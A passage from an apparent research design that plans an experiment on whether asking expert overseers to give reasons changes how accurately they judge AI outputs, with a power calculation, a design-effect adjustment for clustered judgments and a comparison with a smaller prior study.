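
Comparing "reasons before" with "filler" would separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of extra time and effort. Comparing "reasons after" with "no reasons" would show whether expecting to explain changes how people judge. Every expert should first judge a set of outputs without giving reasons, to measure how good they already are. A similar set at the end would show whether any effect lasts after the requirement is removed.

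The main measures would be discrimination (d′), response bias (c) and time. Discrimination would be calculated separately for flaws that are easy to name and flaws that are hard to name. Time matters because slower overseers make fewer judgments.

The number of judgments needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, z₁ is 1.960 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and z₂ is 0.842 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a fall from 80% to 77%:

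n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.77 × 0.23) / 0.03² ≈ 2,940

For experts who lean towards neither accepting nor rejecting, this fall would lower d′ from about 1.68 to 1.48.

The formula assumes that every judgment is independent, but experts differ in ability, so 30 judgments from one expert provide less information than one judgment from each of 30. To allow for this, the developer would multiply n by

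1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of judgments per expert and ρ is the correlation between one expert's judgments in whether they are right. If m is 30 and ρ is 0.05, each group needs about 7,200 judgments from 240 experts, or 960 experts across the four groups. Using each expert's initial score in the analysis could reduce this number. Outputs also differ in difficulty, so all four groups should judge the same large set.

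That is far more than most studies can manage. Yang and colleagues had 51 lawyers and about 1,500 judgments for each method. An experiment of that size could detect a large effect, such as a fall from 80% to 70%, which requires only about 290 independent judgments per group, or roughly 24 experts judging 30 outputs each. It would probably miss a fall of three points, which could still matter to a developer who trains a model on thousands of such judgments.

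Even the full experiment couldn't prove that asking for reasons is harmless. If two groups of the planned size turned out equally accurate, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would still run from about two points worse to two points better.
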